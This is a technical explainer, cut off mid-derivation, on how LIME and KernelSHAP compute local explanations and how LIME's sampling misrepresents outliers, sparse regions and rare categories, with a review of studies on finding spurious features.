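# LIME and sampling-based local explanations for outliers and sparse regions of the data

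## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). More than 21,000 papers had cited that paper by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method's variants. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. It feeds the model many artificial inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simple formula to them, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The formula shows which features pushed the prediction up or down.

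For tabular data, LIME usually generates artificial inputs that resemble the model's training data. An ordinary input therefore has many of them nearby, while an unusual input may have few or none. The explanation for an unusual input may then change from run to run, or describe how the model behaves away from that input. Whether this happens depends on details of the procedure that are easy to overlook.

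A black-box model, written f, is a model that the explainer can only query by giving it an input and getting back an output. The instance, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the single input whose prediction needs explaining. For a bank's credit model, ξ might be one applicant's income and debt, and f(ξ) the predicted probability that this applicant repays. If a classifier has several classes, f stands for the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. The surrogate is the simple model that LIME fits to f's outputs. A local explanation consists of the surrogate's coefficients, which are meant to describe f only near ξ. A feature that matters a great deal to f overall may not matter near ξ, and vice versa.

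### The procedure for tables

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes LIME for tabular data step by step, closely following the default software.

LIME first builds interpretable features, which are yes-or-no statements that a person can understand. It cuts each numerical column into bins at the quartiles of the reference data, which is the dataset the software takes its statistics from, usually the training set. "Income" becomes "income between 30,000 and 42,000". The instance falls into one bin per feature.

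The software then generates the sampled points. For each point xᵢ, it picks a bin at random for every feature, then draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve with the bin's own mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. Alongside xᵢ it stores a row of zeros and ones, zᵢ, with a 1 for each feature on which xᵢ landed in the same bin as ξ. The draws for different features are independent, so the sampled points don't reproduce correlations in the reference data. Two instances that share all their bins get sampled points from the same distribution, even if their exact positions differ.

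The software then queries f at every sampled point and gives each point a weight,

πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / (2ν²)),

where Dᵢ is the distance from the point to the instance and ν, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With binned features, Dᵢ² is simply the number of features on which the point's bin differs from the bin of ξ. A point that shares every bin has weight 1. This is a coarse notion of distance, since a point just across a bin boundary counts as different even if it nearly touches ξ.

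Finally the software fits the surrogate. Among all candidate surrogates g in a class G, here the linear models, it looks for the one that minimises

Σᵢ πᵢ · (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the n sampled points. Each term is the squared difference between the black-box model's output and the surrogate's, multiplied by the point's weight, so errors close to ξ count more than errors far away. Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make Ω infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients, which caps the length of the explanation. Exact minimisation under this cap is intractable, so they first choose K features with the Lasso, a regression that forces many coefficients to zero, and then fit those K by least squares. The software instead defaults to ridge regression, where Ω(g) is λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. This pulls every coefficient towards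 zero without making any of them exactly zero. The explanation lists the largest coefficients, each with its bin.

### The defaults

According to its official documentation, the LIME package by default samples 5,000 points for tabular data, uses quartile bins and includes at most ten features in the explanation. The kernel width is 0.75·√d for d features, and the ridge penalty λ is 1. The first of the 5,000 rows is the instance itself, which has the full weight of 1. But it is only one row among thousands, so the surrogate may not agree with f at ξ.

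Two differences in notation can confuse readers who compare sources. Ribeiro and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), without the factor 2 that the code contains, so the same σ gives a narrower neighbourhood in their formula than in the software. Garreau and von Luxburg keep the factor 2 but give the default width as √(0.75d), which is about 15% larger than the code's 0.75·√d.

The default width is so large that every sampled point gets at least about 0.41 times the weight of a point that shares all of ξ's bins. The minimum occurs when a point differs from ξ in every one of the d bins. Then Dᵢ² = d, and the weight is exp(−d / (2 · 0.5625 · d)), or about 0.41, whatever d is.

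A user can switch the binning off. The software then draws each feature from a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of the reference data, and measures distance on the standardised values. This distance has no upper limit. The option `sample_around_instance`, which takes effect only in this mode, moves the centre of the bell curve from the mean of the reference data to ξ. It is off by default, so most of the points sampled for an outlier are far away from it.

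### An example by hand

For example, a model f might predict loan repayment from two features, income and debt. It returns 0.9 when income is above the median of the reference data and debt is outside its top quarter, and 0.3 otherwise. An unremarkable applicant ξ has an income in the third quarter and a debt in the second, so f(ξ) = 0.9. The default width is 0.75·√2, about 1.06. A sampled point that differs from ξ in one bin has weight 0.64, and one that differs in both has weight 0.41.

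| Sampled points | Expected number | Weight | Average output of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same income bin, same debt bin | 312 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Same income bin, other debt bin | 938 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Other income bin, same debt bin | 938 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Other income bin, other debt bin | 2,812 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The 0.70 in the second row is the average over the three other debt bins, two of which still give 0.9 and one of which gives 0.3. The rest of the column is calculated the same way.

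Because the draws for income and debt are independent, each coefficient is the weighted average output over the points that share the applicant's bin minus the weighted average over the points that do not. This follows from the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg prove for large samples. The difference is 0.768 − 0.456 = 0.312 for income and 0.637 − 0.525 = 0.112 for debt. The ridge penalty changes these figures by less than 0.001. LIME would report that an income in the third quarter raises the predicted chance of repayment by 0.31 and a debt in the second quarter raises it by 0.11.

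The coefficients have the right signs and are in the right order, but their sizes need careful interpretation. If the applicant's income fell below the median, the output of f would drop by 0.6, about twice the income coefficient. The coefficient is smaller because it compares the third quarter with all the other quarters together, and the top quarter is just as good for this applicant as the third. The weights have very little effect here, since without them the coefficients would be 0.30 and 0.10.

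The surrogate also has an intercept of 0.418. Adding the two coefficients to it gives the surrogate's output at ξ, which is 0.84, compared with a true value of 0.90. The software reports the surrogate's output along with a weighted R², the share of the weighted variation in f's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. R² is only 0.28 here because two yes-or-no features cannot capture how f varies among the three "other" bins of each column. An explanation can therefore get the main point right even when R² is low.

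### Text and images

For text, the interpretable features are the words of the document. The software makes each sampled point by choosing how many distinct words to delete, picking that many at random, and removing every occurrence of them. For images, it first divides the picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, and then keeps or blanks each patch with equal probability. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the blanked patches, while the current software fills each with its own average colour. zᵢ records which words or patches remain. Sampled texts and images are therefore always copies of the instance with parts deleted or blanked, whereas the software generates sampled table rows from the statistics of the reference data.

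Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as an example. A decision tree gives it a 0.99 probability of being spam. In the five shortened versions that Molnar prints, the probability stays at 0.99 when "channel!" is kept and falls to 0.17 when it is removed. The explanation therefore gives "channel!" a large coefficient and the other words it lists a coefficient of zero.

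By default, LIME samples 5,000 points for a document and 1,000 for an image. The default kernel widths, 25 for text and 0.25 for images, are equivalent because the text code multiplies its distances by 100. Both use cosine distance, which depends on the share of words or image patches that remain. A copy with half of them missing has a weight of 0.50.

The width also changes what the coefficients measure. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives both limits for a surrogate with an intercept and no penalty. As the width shrinks towards zero, each coefficient approaches the leave-one-out effect, the change in f when only that word or patch is removed. As the width grows without limit, each coefficient approaches the Banzhaf value, the effect of adding the feature averaged over all combinations of the others. The two values can differ greatly if the model's output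 depends on combinations of features.

LIME cannot explain some model behaviour at any kernel width. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains an image prediction by listing patches of the image, and no list of patches can express that the colour of the whole picture was decisive.

### KernelSHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes Kernel SHAP, now usually written KernelSHAP, a close relative of LIME that runs the same kind of regression with different weights. It also switches features on and off, filling in the missing ones from reference data, and fits a linear surrogate, but without a penalty. A combination that keeps k of M features has weight (M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k)), where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With four features,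 the combinations that keep one or three have weight 0.25 and those that keep two have 0.125. A combination that keeps almost nothing weighs as much as one that keeps almost everything, so the weights no longer depend on closeness to the instance. At k = 0 and k = M the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match f exactly at the instance, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and that LIME lacks. The resulting coefficients are Shapley values, a concept from game theory. Each is the average change in the output when its feature is added to the others, taken over all orders in which features can be added. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that drawing combinations with probabilities proportional to these weights and then fitting an unweighted regression works equally well.

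### Outliers, sparse regions and off-distribution inputs

"Unusual" can mean several things, and an input can be unusual in one sense but not another. An outlier is an instance far from nearly all of the reference data, such as a loan applicant with fifty times the median income. A sparse region is a part of the input space with few reference data points, and it need not lie at the edge. If a firm employs only apprentices and people close to retirement, a forty-year-old is near the average age of the staff but has almost no neighbours in the data. An input is off-distribution if the process behind the data would almost never produce it. For example, a 20-square-metre flat with six bedrooms is off-distribution, even though small flats and six-bedroom homes both exist.

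An outlier can be genuine. Very rich people do occasionally apply for loans, and a bank has good reason to want their cases explained. Off-distribution inputs, however, are often artificial, and the sampled points can be among them. For example, a procedure that draws floor area and number of bedrooms independently will eventually produce an impossible flat.

### Stability and fidelity

The term "unstable" is also used for several different problems with LIME. Knab and colleagues define the stability issue to include changes in the explanation after small changes to the input, after repeated runs, and after changes to the sampling or the underlying model. These problems have different causes and remedies.

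An explanation is repeatable if the same instance, model and settings give the same explanation with a new random seed. Ribeiro and colleagues expected their method to be "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weights, but Molnar reports getting different explanations when he repeated the sampling. Sampling more points helps, since Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of points, n, grows. They advise making n as large as possible, but their guarantee is weak for narrow kernels and covers only instances inside the range of the reference data. Fixing the random seed also makes the output identical each time, but this only hides the variation.

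Input stability means that nearly identical instances get nearly identical explanations. With the default bins, instances that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but two nearly identical instances on either side of a bin boundary can get completely different ones.

Sensitivity to settings is how much an explanation depends on choices such as the kernel width or the number of bins. Molnar's *LIME* chapter takes a model whose prediction is a curved function of one feature and compares three surrogates fitted at the same instance with different kernel widths. Depending on the width, the feature appears to raise the prediction, lower it, or have no effect. Rerunning any one of the three fits with a new seed would not reveal this sensitivity.

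Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black-box model near the instance. It can be low because the sampled points are in the wrong place, or because a linear formula is too simple to match the model there.

An explanation can be highly repeatable and still be wrong. For example, suppose a model f has a single feature whose reference values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. It returns 0.5 for values up to 75, 0.1 between 75 and 80, and 0.9 above 80. The instance ξ has the value 78, so f(ξ) = 0.1, which is 0.4 lower than the output for the first three quarters of the reference data.

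LIME's top bin runs from 75 to 100. About 88% of the sampled points in it lie above 80, where f returns 0.9, so the average output in the bin is about 0.81. Outside the bin, the average is 0.5. The coefficient is therefore +0.31, and LIME shows a value above 75 as raising the prediction. With 5,000 sampled points, nearly every run gives a coefficient within 0.02 of that figure, and more points reduce the spread further. The sign is wrong every time, so rerunning LIME cannot expose the error. Comparing outputs at the instance does expose it, because the surrogate returns about 0.81 and the black-box model returns 0.1.

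## Why do explanations of unusual cases matter for judging a model?

People often explain predictions to find out whether a model relies on sensible features or on spurious ones, which go with the right answer in the training data but not where people will use the model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recall a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Such a model can do well in testing and then fail on horses without the tag.

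The argument for looking at unusual cases has five steps:

1. In most of the data the spurious feature and the genuine one point to the same answer, so accuracy cannot show which of them the model uses.
2. In a few rare cases, such as a horse without a tag, they point to different answers.
3. A correct explanation of a rare case shows which feature decided the prediction, and shows it more clearly than an explanation of a typical case would.
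4. The explanation that the user actually gets is correct there.
5. The model uses the same feature in other cases.

If all of this holds, a few explanations of rare cases can reveal more about a model than hundreds of explanations of typical ones. LIME is weakest on correctness, because the points it samples for tabular data seldom resemble an unusual instance. The rest of the argument also needs testing.

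### Accuracy can hide the problem

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that test accuracy can favour a classifier that does worse on new data. They used 20 newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussion posts, to train a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It got 94.0% of the test posts right. They then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and on these it scored 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A second version, trained after they had removed many features that do not generalise, scored lower on the test posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

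One misleading word was "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. It appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism class, so only about one post in 450 contains the word and belongs to the other class. Misclassifying all of these posts would lower accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

Test data usually have the same fault as the training data because they come from the same source. Delzer and Bender add that validation sets often contain too few exceptional cases to choose between models reliably.

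### Cases that separate the features

The best-known rare case in this literature is a husky on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, which they chose so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The training set therefore had no huskies on snow, though these are not unusual in real life. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

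The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, eight of which were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

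This is decent evidence that explanations can help, but weak evidence about rare cases. The students saw all ten explanations together, so the experiment cannot show whether the husky's explanation convinced them more than those for the ordinary wolves. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Also, 12 students had already named snow from the predictions alone, although they all suggested other patterns too.

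When the features of a case disagree, however, the prediction itself is evidence of which features the model relies on, and an explanation may add little. *UNMASK* (2026) uses such cases to find shortcuts in text classifiers. For each candidate cue, it takes the training texts that contain the cue but have a contradicting label. If the classifier predicts the cue's usual label on these texts significantly more often than it does without the cue, *UNMASK* keeps the cue as a suspected shortcut. This first screening needs no explanations, but it does need a list of candidate cues and enough labelled exceptions, and explanations are most useful when neither is available.

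Sometimes the data contain no exceptions that would expose the problem. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One method in the project learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule would have become dangerous only if a hospital had used it to send asthmatics home.

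Testing on held-out patients could not have revealed this problem, because the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care. Finding it required a readable rule and a reader who knew that asthma is dangerous. The team decided not to use the project's most accurate model, a neural network, on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem but could not tell what else the network had learned.

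Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on 14,199 of these patients with a model whose prediction is a sum of separate effects, each of which a doctor can inspect as a graph. The model found the asthma pattern again and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspect the same cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later AAAS conference abstract, the old neural network had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

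### Would a typical case reveal the feature anyway?

For text, LIME makes artificial exceptions by deleting words, so it does not need a natural one. Ribeiro and colleagues found "Posting", "Host" and "Re" this way when they explained a single post.

Their experiments with human subjects support the same conclusion. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, explanations from the original and the cleaned newsgroup classifiers side by side. Each worker saw six documents with up to six words highlighted in each, then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, reports that 75% chose correctly when the documents were picked at random, and so would nearly all have been ordinary ones. In another experiment, workers marked words that the classifier should not use. Three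 rounds of deleting these words and retraining took each chain of workers just under 11 minutes in total, and the classifier then did much better on the web pages, which none of the workers knew existed.

A simulation with planted features gave a similar result. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to a collection of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They trained pairs of random forests, models that average many decision trees, until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, LIME's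 explanations led to the better forest more often than those of a simpler method that removes features one after another. The simulated user could already identify the artificial features, so the test shows only that LIME's explanations include them.

So the objection is a good one when the spurious feature is common and plainly irrelevant, but less convincing otherwise. A word that is not in a document cannot appear in its explanation, so a spurious word that occurs in one document in a thousand won't show up until someone explains a document that contains it. In a table, however, every patient's row has an entry for asthma, and a correct explanation for a patient without it could list "no asthma" as raising the risk. But if the explanation shows only ten of the 46 features, "no asthma" might not be among them.

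Another difficulty arises when either of two features is enough for the prediction. Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 for atheism if a post contains "Posting" or "godless", and 0.1 if it contains neither. In a post with both words, deleting one doesn't change the prediction, so LIME with a very narrow kernel gives both a coefficient of zero. With a very wide kernel it gives each 0.4, the average of no effect when the other word is present and 0.8 when it is absent. The wide kernel would give the same coefficients for a classifier that starts at 0.1 and adds 0.4 for each word. But that classifier would return only 0.5 for a post containing "Posting" alone. An explanation of this rarer post distinguishes the two classifiers, because the coefficient of "Posting" is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second at any kernel width.

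A reader must also notice that something is wrong. Treating snow as evidence of a wolf may look reasonable when the animal is a wolf, but it is harder to defend when the animal is a husky. Common sense makes this seem plausible to me, but the husky experiment did not test it.

It is easy to generalise too quickly from one case to the whole model, because a local explanation holds only near its instance. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), users often drew conclusions outside an explanation's scope. The husky example avoids this problem only because the classifier's makers had checked its behaviour on 60 other photographs.

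### How LIME's authors choose the cases to show

Nobody has time to read an explanation for every prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed submodular pick, a rule that selects B instances for a person to inspect. It first runs LIME on every instance in a dataset and stores the absolute coefficient of feature j for instance i as Wᵢⱼ. For text, the importance of a feature is then

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ),

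so a feature scores highly if it has large coefficients, or if it turns up in many explanations. The value of a set of instances is the sum of Iⱼ over all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Finding the best set is intractable, so the rule adds one instance at a time, always the one that contributes most importance not yet covered. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

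The method deliberately favours recurring features to represent the model's overall behaviour, so rare features tend to get low importance scores. Among 1,000 documents, a word with a coefficient of 0.1 in 400 explanations has an importance of √40, about 6.3, while a word with a coefficient of 0.8 in two explanations has an importance of √1.6, about 1.3. A document containing the second word is picked early only if its other words are important and not yet covered. Even in the LIME paper's toy example, with five documents and five words, the two selected documents leave out one of the less common words.

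The rule also ignores labels and mistakes. Once an atheist post has covered "Posting", a Christian post with the same word adds no further coverage for it, even though the word points to the wrong class in that post. Submodular pick beat random selection in the newsgroup and planted-feature experiments, but in both, the bad features were common enough for a rule of this kind to find.

Other researchers have tried to make the exceptions visible. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that people need typical examples and also "criticism", cases that the typical examples fail to represent. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, object that submodular pick does not report how many cases each selected explanation stands for. Their method groups explanations that rank the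 features similarly and reports the size of each group. On 2,000 artificial cases, where one feature decided 75% of the answers and another the rest, it sorted LIME's explanations into groups of 1,436 and 564. But a quarter of the data is not rare, and Delzer and Bender found that a related clustering method for images, Spectral Relevance Analysis, struggles when the exceptional groups are very small.

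### Spurious features that nobody suspects

In the experiments of 2016 the researchers knew what was wrong with the model. Later studies asked whether explanations help people who don't.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. Given only the backgrounds, the network still chose the matching animal 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned to use the background as a shortcut. LIME and most of the other methods they tested highlighted the background. They also measured how similar each explanation was to one that gives the background all the importance. LIME scored 0.59 on this measure, where random noise scores almost zero. These were typical images, which again supports the view that a typical case can be enough to reveal a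 shortcut.

People relied less on the explanations than this would suggest. In the same paper, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for sale. They saw explanations from three gradient-based methods, not LIME. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the background shortcut, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the explanations highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the shortcut model. Across the faults in the study, participants judged models mainly by whether their predictions were right.

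The follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), examined unsuspected features directly. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as spurious if adding the signal to other images made it predict the associated class more than 85% of the time. When the image contained the tag, the four attribution methods they tested generally highlighted it, but they did much worse with the blur. On images without the signal, the explanations did not reliably show that the model was spurious. For bone-age X-rays, three of the methods produced explanations that were only weakly similar between the spurious and the sound model, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. A user with a single model could not see this difference, because they would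 have no sound model to compare it with.

The methods also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag for models that did not use it. In a study with 200 participants, those who had not been warned about possible spurious signals did not clearly reject the faulty model with any type of explanation. Among those who had been warned, only users of a method that tests for a concept they name in advance clearly rejected it. Neither part of the work included LIME. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining inputs that contain the suspected signal. This complicates the argument about rare cases, because someone must already suspect a signal to know which rare cases to examine. Examining outliers in general requires no prior suspicion, but an outlier may be unusual in a way unrelated to the spurious feature.

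*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective even for unknown signals, and proposes a score for comparing explainers of every type. Even if a signal leaves a measurable trace in the explanations, a person still has to notice it. In the closest test of LIME on tabular data, Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, gave 21 people, mostly computer science students, a housing dataset with deliberate faults. He had altered the incomes for a quarter of the more expensive homes and swapped the names of two columns, longitude and number of households. Only one participant found a fault with LIME and two with SHAP, although participants felt they understood the model well. The sample is small and the faults were errors in the data rather than shortcuts the model had learned, so this is only indirect evidence about spurious features.

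Newer work gives mixed evidence on whether explanations reveal shortcuts. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a small white square to the corner of every training image of a car. On images with the square, the peak of the explanation lands on it 96% of the time for one common method and 100% for another. On images without it, the peak still lands in the empty corner 56% and 92% of the time, perhaps because when a marker always appears in the same place, its absence is also informative. The textbook says such tools help "only if you know to check". *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces predictions to regions of particular training images and reports finding shortcuts that conventional explanations miss. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for sounds that recur across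 many explanations. Like submodular pick, this approach seems better suited to common shortcuts than to rare ones.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports the most troubling result for unusual inputs. The researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one with no watermarks. All five explanation methods tested, which again did not include LIME, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever version the network was trained on. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, but whether the watermark had appeared mostly on dogs or equally on both classes in training explained only 2% to 3%.

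The networks trained without any watermarked images gave the watermark the most importance. These networks did worse on watermarked images than on clean ones, so the watermark probably did affect their outputs, and the explanations were not necessarily wrong. But a user who sees a feature highlighted in an unusual input cannot tell from the highlighting alone whether the model learned to rely on that feature or whether the feature was absent from its training data.

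## What does LIME compute for an instance far from the training data?

A rare case can show what a model relies on only if its explanation is correct. For tabular data, that depends first on where LIME puts its sampled points. LIME uses binned sampling by default. If the user switches the bins off, it uses mean-centred sampling, or instance-centred sampling if `sample_around_instance` is also on. For an outlier, the three methods put the sampled points in quite different parts of the input space, and each goes wrong in a different way.

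### Binned sampling

LIME puts a value outside the range of the reference data into the top or bottom quartile bin without warning the user. In its source code, the bin boundaries for each feature are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the reference data. Any value above the third boundary goes into the top bin, however large it is, and any value at or below the first goes into the bottom bin. Gruber, in *LIME and Sampling*, describes the same behaviour in the R version.

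The software prints the top bin without an upper limit, as in "income > 42,000", but it samples points for that bin from a bell curve cut off at the largest value in the reference data. An applicant with fifty times the median income therefore gets an explanation based on people in the top quarter of the reference data, and the applicant's own row is the only one beyond the range of that data.

The loan example worked by hand relied on a large-sample formula that Garreau and von Luxburg prove. With d features, p bins per feature and no penalty, the coefficient of feature j approaches

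βⱼ = pc / (cᵈ(pc − 1)) · (pc · E[π zⱼ f(x)] − E[π f(x)]), where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · exp(−1/(2ν²)).

E is the average over sampled points. As before, π is a point's weight and zⱼ is its value, zero or one, for feature j. The expression is the difference between the weighted average outputs inside and outside the bin, and it depends on ξ only through the bins ξ falls into.

The proof does not cover instances outside the range of the reference data, for which the paper's pseudocode would find no bin. The software does assign them a bin, and an instance affects the sampled points only through its bin. The formula therefore also holds for outliers, apart from the influence of the instance's own row, which is usually tiny. With a single feature, about 1,250 of the 5,000 points share ξ's bin, and if the model outputs a probability, one more row changes the coefficient by less than 0.001.

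For two features, the bound in the proof requires about 10¹⁶ points for the formula to hold with an error below 0.1 and 95% probability. This is far too cautious. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, 5,000 points were enough for the average coefficients to match the predicted ones.

For a linear model, LIME gives an outlier almost the same coefficient as any other instance in the same bin. Let f(x) = s·x, with a single feature whose reference values are spread evenly from −10 to 10. The four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. For any instance above 5, the average output is 7.5s inside the bin and −2.5s outside it, so the coefficient is 10s. Instances at 6, 9 and 50 all get this coefficient, except that the instance's own row adds about 0.03s at 50. KernelSHAP instead multiplies the slope by the instance's distance from the mean, which gives 6s, 9s and 50s.

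The coefficient of 10s correctly describes the top quarter of the data, where f is on average 10s higher than elsewhere, but it contains no information about an instance at 50. Finer bins do not help. LIME's documentation offers deciles as an alternative to quartiles, and these would separate the instance at 6 from the one at 9, but 9 and 50 would still share a bin with a coefficient of 10s. For evenly spread data and a linear model, the outermost bin gets this coefficient whatever the number of bins.

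#### Effects of distant points

LIME can also report an effect where the model has none. Suppose f returns 1 for applicants with an income in the third quarter and a debt in the lowest quarter, and 0 for everyone else. For an applicant with an income in the third quarter and a debt a hundred times the largest in the reference data, changing the income alone would leave the output at 0. With the default width, the formula still gives the income bin a coefficient of +0.22, because sampled points in that bin with debts in the lowest quarter get an output of 1.

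The weights do little to prevent this. A point with a tiny debt and a point with a debt in the third quarter each differ from the applicant in one bin, so they get the same weight. Garreau and von Luxburg found this artefact in decision trees and in models built from bell-shaped bumps. They expect it to be less visible with many features, because a distant region then seldom lines up with the instance. They suggest that weights based on more than the bins might reduce it.

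#### Kernel width

The width ν determines how much such distant points count, and it can even reverse the sign of a coefficient. Take an applicant in the top quarter for both income and debt, and a model with these outputs:

| | Debt in the top quarter | Lower debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the top quarter | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lower income | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With a very narrow kernel, only points whose debt is in the top quarter affect the fit, and the income coefficient is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. With a very wide kernel, all points have equal weight, and the coefficient is +0.125. At the default width of 1.06, it is +0.06. The sign changes at a width of about 0.79.

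Garreau and von Luxburg saw the same thing in a model trained on wine data, where one of the first four coefficients changed sign as they varied ν. They call this worrying because a user would misread whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction. They advise keeping ν large and consider the default satisfactory. A narrow kernel also has few nearby samples to use, because with ten features a sampled point shares all of ξ's bins only about once in a million draws.

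They also write that every coefficient tends to zero as ν shrinks. This is true of the software, where the ridge penalty dominates the fit once nearly all the weights have vanished, but not of their formula, which has no penalty and approaches the leave-one-out effect (−0.4 in the example). For a linear model, their own result does not depend on ν.

#### Gaps in the middle of the data

LIME has a similar problem in sparse regions inside the range of the data. Suppose the firm that employs only apprentices and people close to retirement has 100 of each, aged 18 to 22 and 60 to 64. The software calculates a median of 41, halfway across the gap. A 40-year-old falls in the second bin, which runs from 20 to 41. All the reference values in that bin lie between 20 and 22, so nearly all the sampled ages do too. The 40-year-old therefore gets the same explanation as a 21-year-old, and a 42-year-old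 colleague gets the same explanation as a 61-year-old.

For instances near the middle, LIME can also miss a feature's effect entirely. If the data are evenly spread and a user chooses five bins instead of four, the central bin has the same mean as the other four combined. Garreau and von Luxburg show that a linear feature then gets a coefficient of zero in that bin, whatever its slope. With four bins there is no central bin, but the coefficient changes sign at the median. In the example with values from −10 to 10, it is −3.3s just below zero and +3.3s just above.

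#### One extreme value in the reference data

If the outlier is itself part of the reference data, it can distort the explanations of other instances. Suppose a column holds 1,000 values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and one value of 10,000, perhaps a typing error. The top bin then runs from 75 to 10,000. Its 251 values have a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of about 624, and the software uses both for its bell curve.

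The points LIME draws from this bin average about 590, and about 97% of them lie above 100, where the reference data have a single value. For a linear model with slope s, the coefficient of the top bin rises from 50 × s to about 555 × s, even for an ordinary instance at 90. The explanation of the extreme value hardly improves, because almost none of the sampled points exceed 2,500. Garreau and von Luxburg note that normal distributions fit heavy-tailed data, such as financial data, poorly, and they knew of no version of LIME that samples from heavier-tailed distributions.

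#### Rare categories

An instance can also be unusual because of a category, such as a rare profession. The software draws categories in proportion to their frequency in the reference data, whichever of the three kinds of sampling it uses for numeric features. If one row in a thousand has the category, about five of the 5,000 sampled points will have it, and the coefficient depends on those five and the instance's own row. If one row in ten thousand has it, 61% of runs will not draw it at all. Gruber warns that in the R version this leaves no information about the category. The Python version keeps the instance's own row, but that row is then the only evidence for the coefficient, and the ridge penalty roughly halves the coefficient.

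### Mean-centred sampling

Without bins, the weights depend on actual distance from ξ, which removes the artefacts of binning. But LIME still draws its points from the middle of the data, and weighting them cannot add points near ξ.

For independent, normally distributed features, measured in standard deviations from their means, the effect has an exact formula. The software draws a feature value x with a probability proportional to exp(−x²/2) and multiplies its weight by exp(−(x − ξⱼ)²/(2ν²)), where ξⱼ is the instance's value for that feature. Completing the square in x turns the product into

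exp(−ξⱼ²/(2(1 + ν²))) · exp(−(x − m)²/(2v)), with m = ξⱼ/(1 + ν²) and v = ν²/(1 + ν²).

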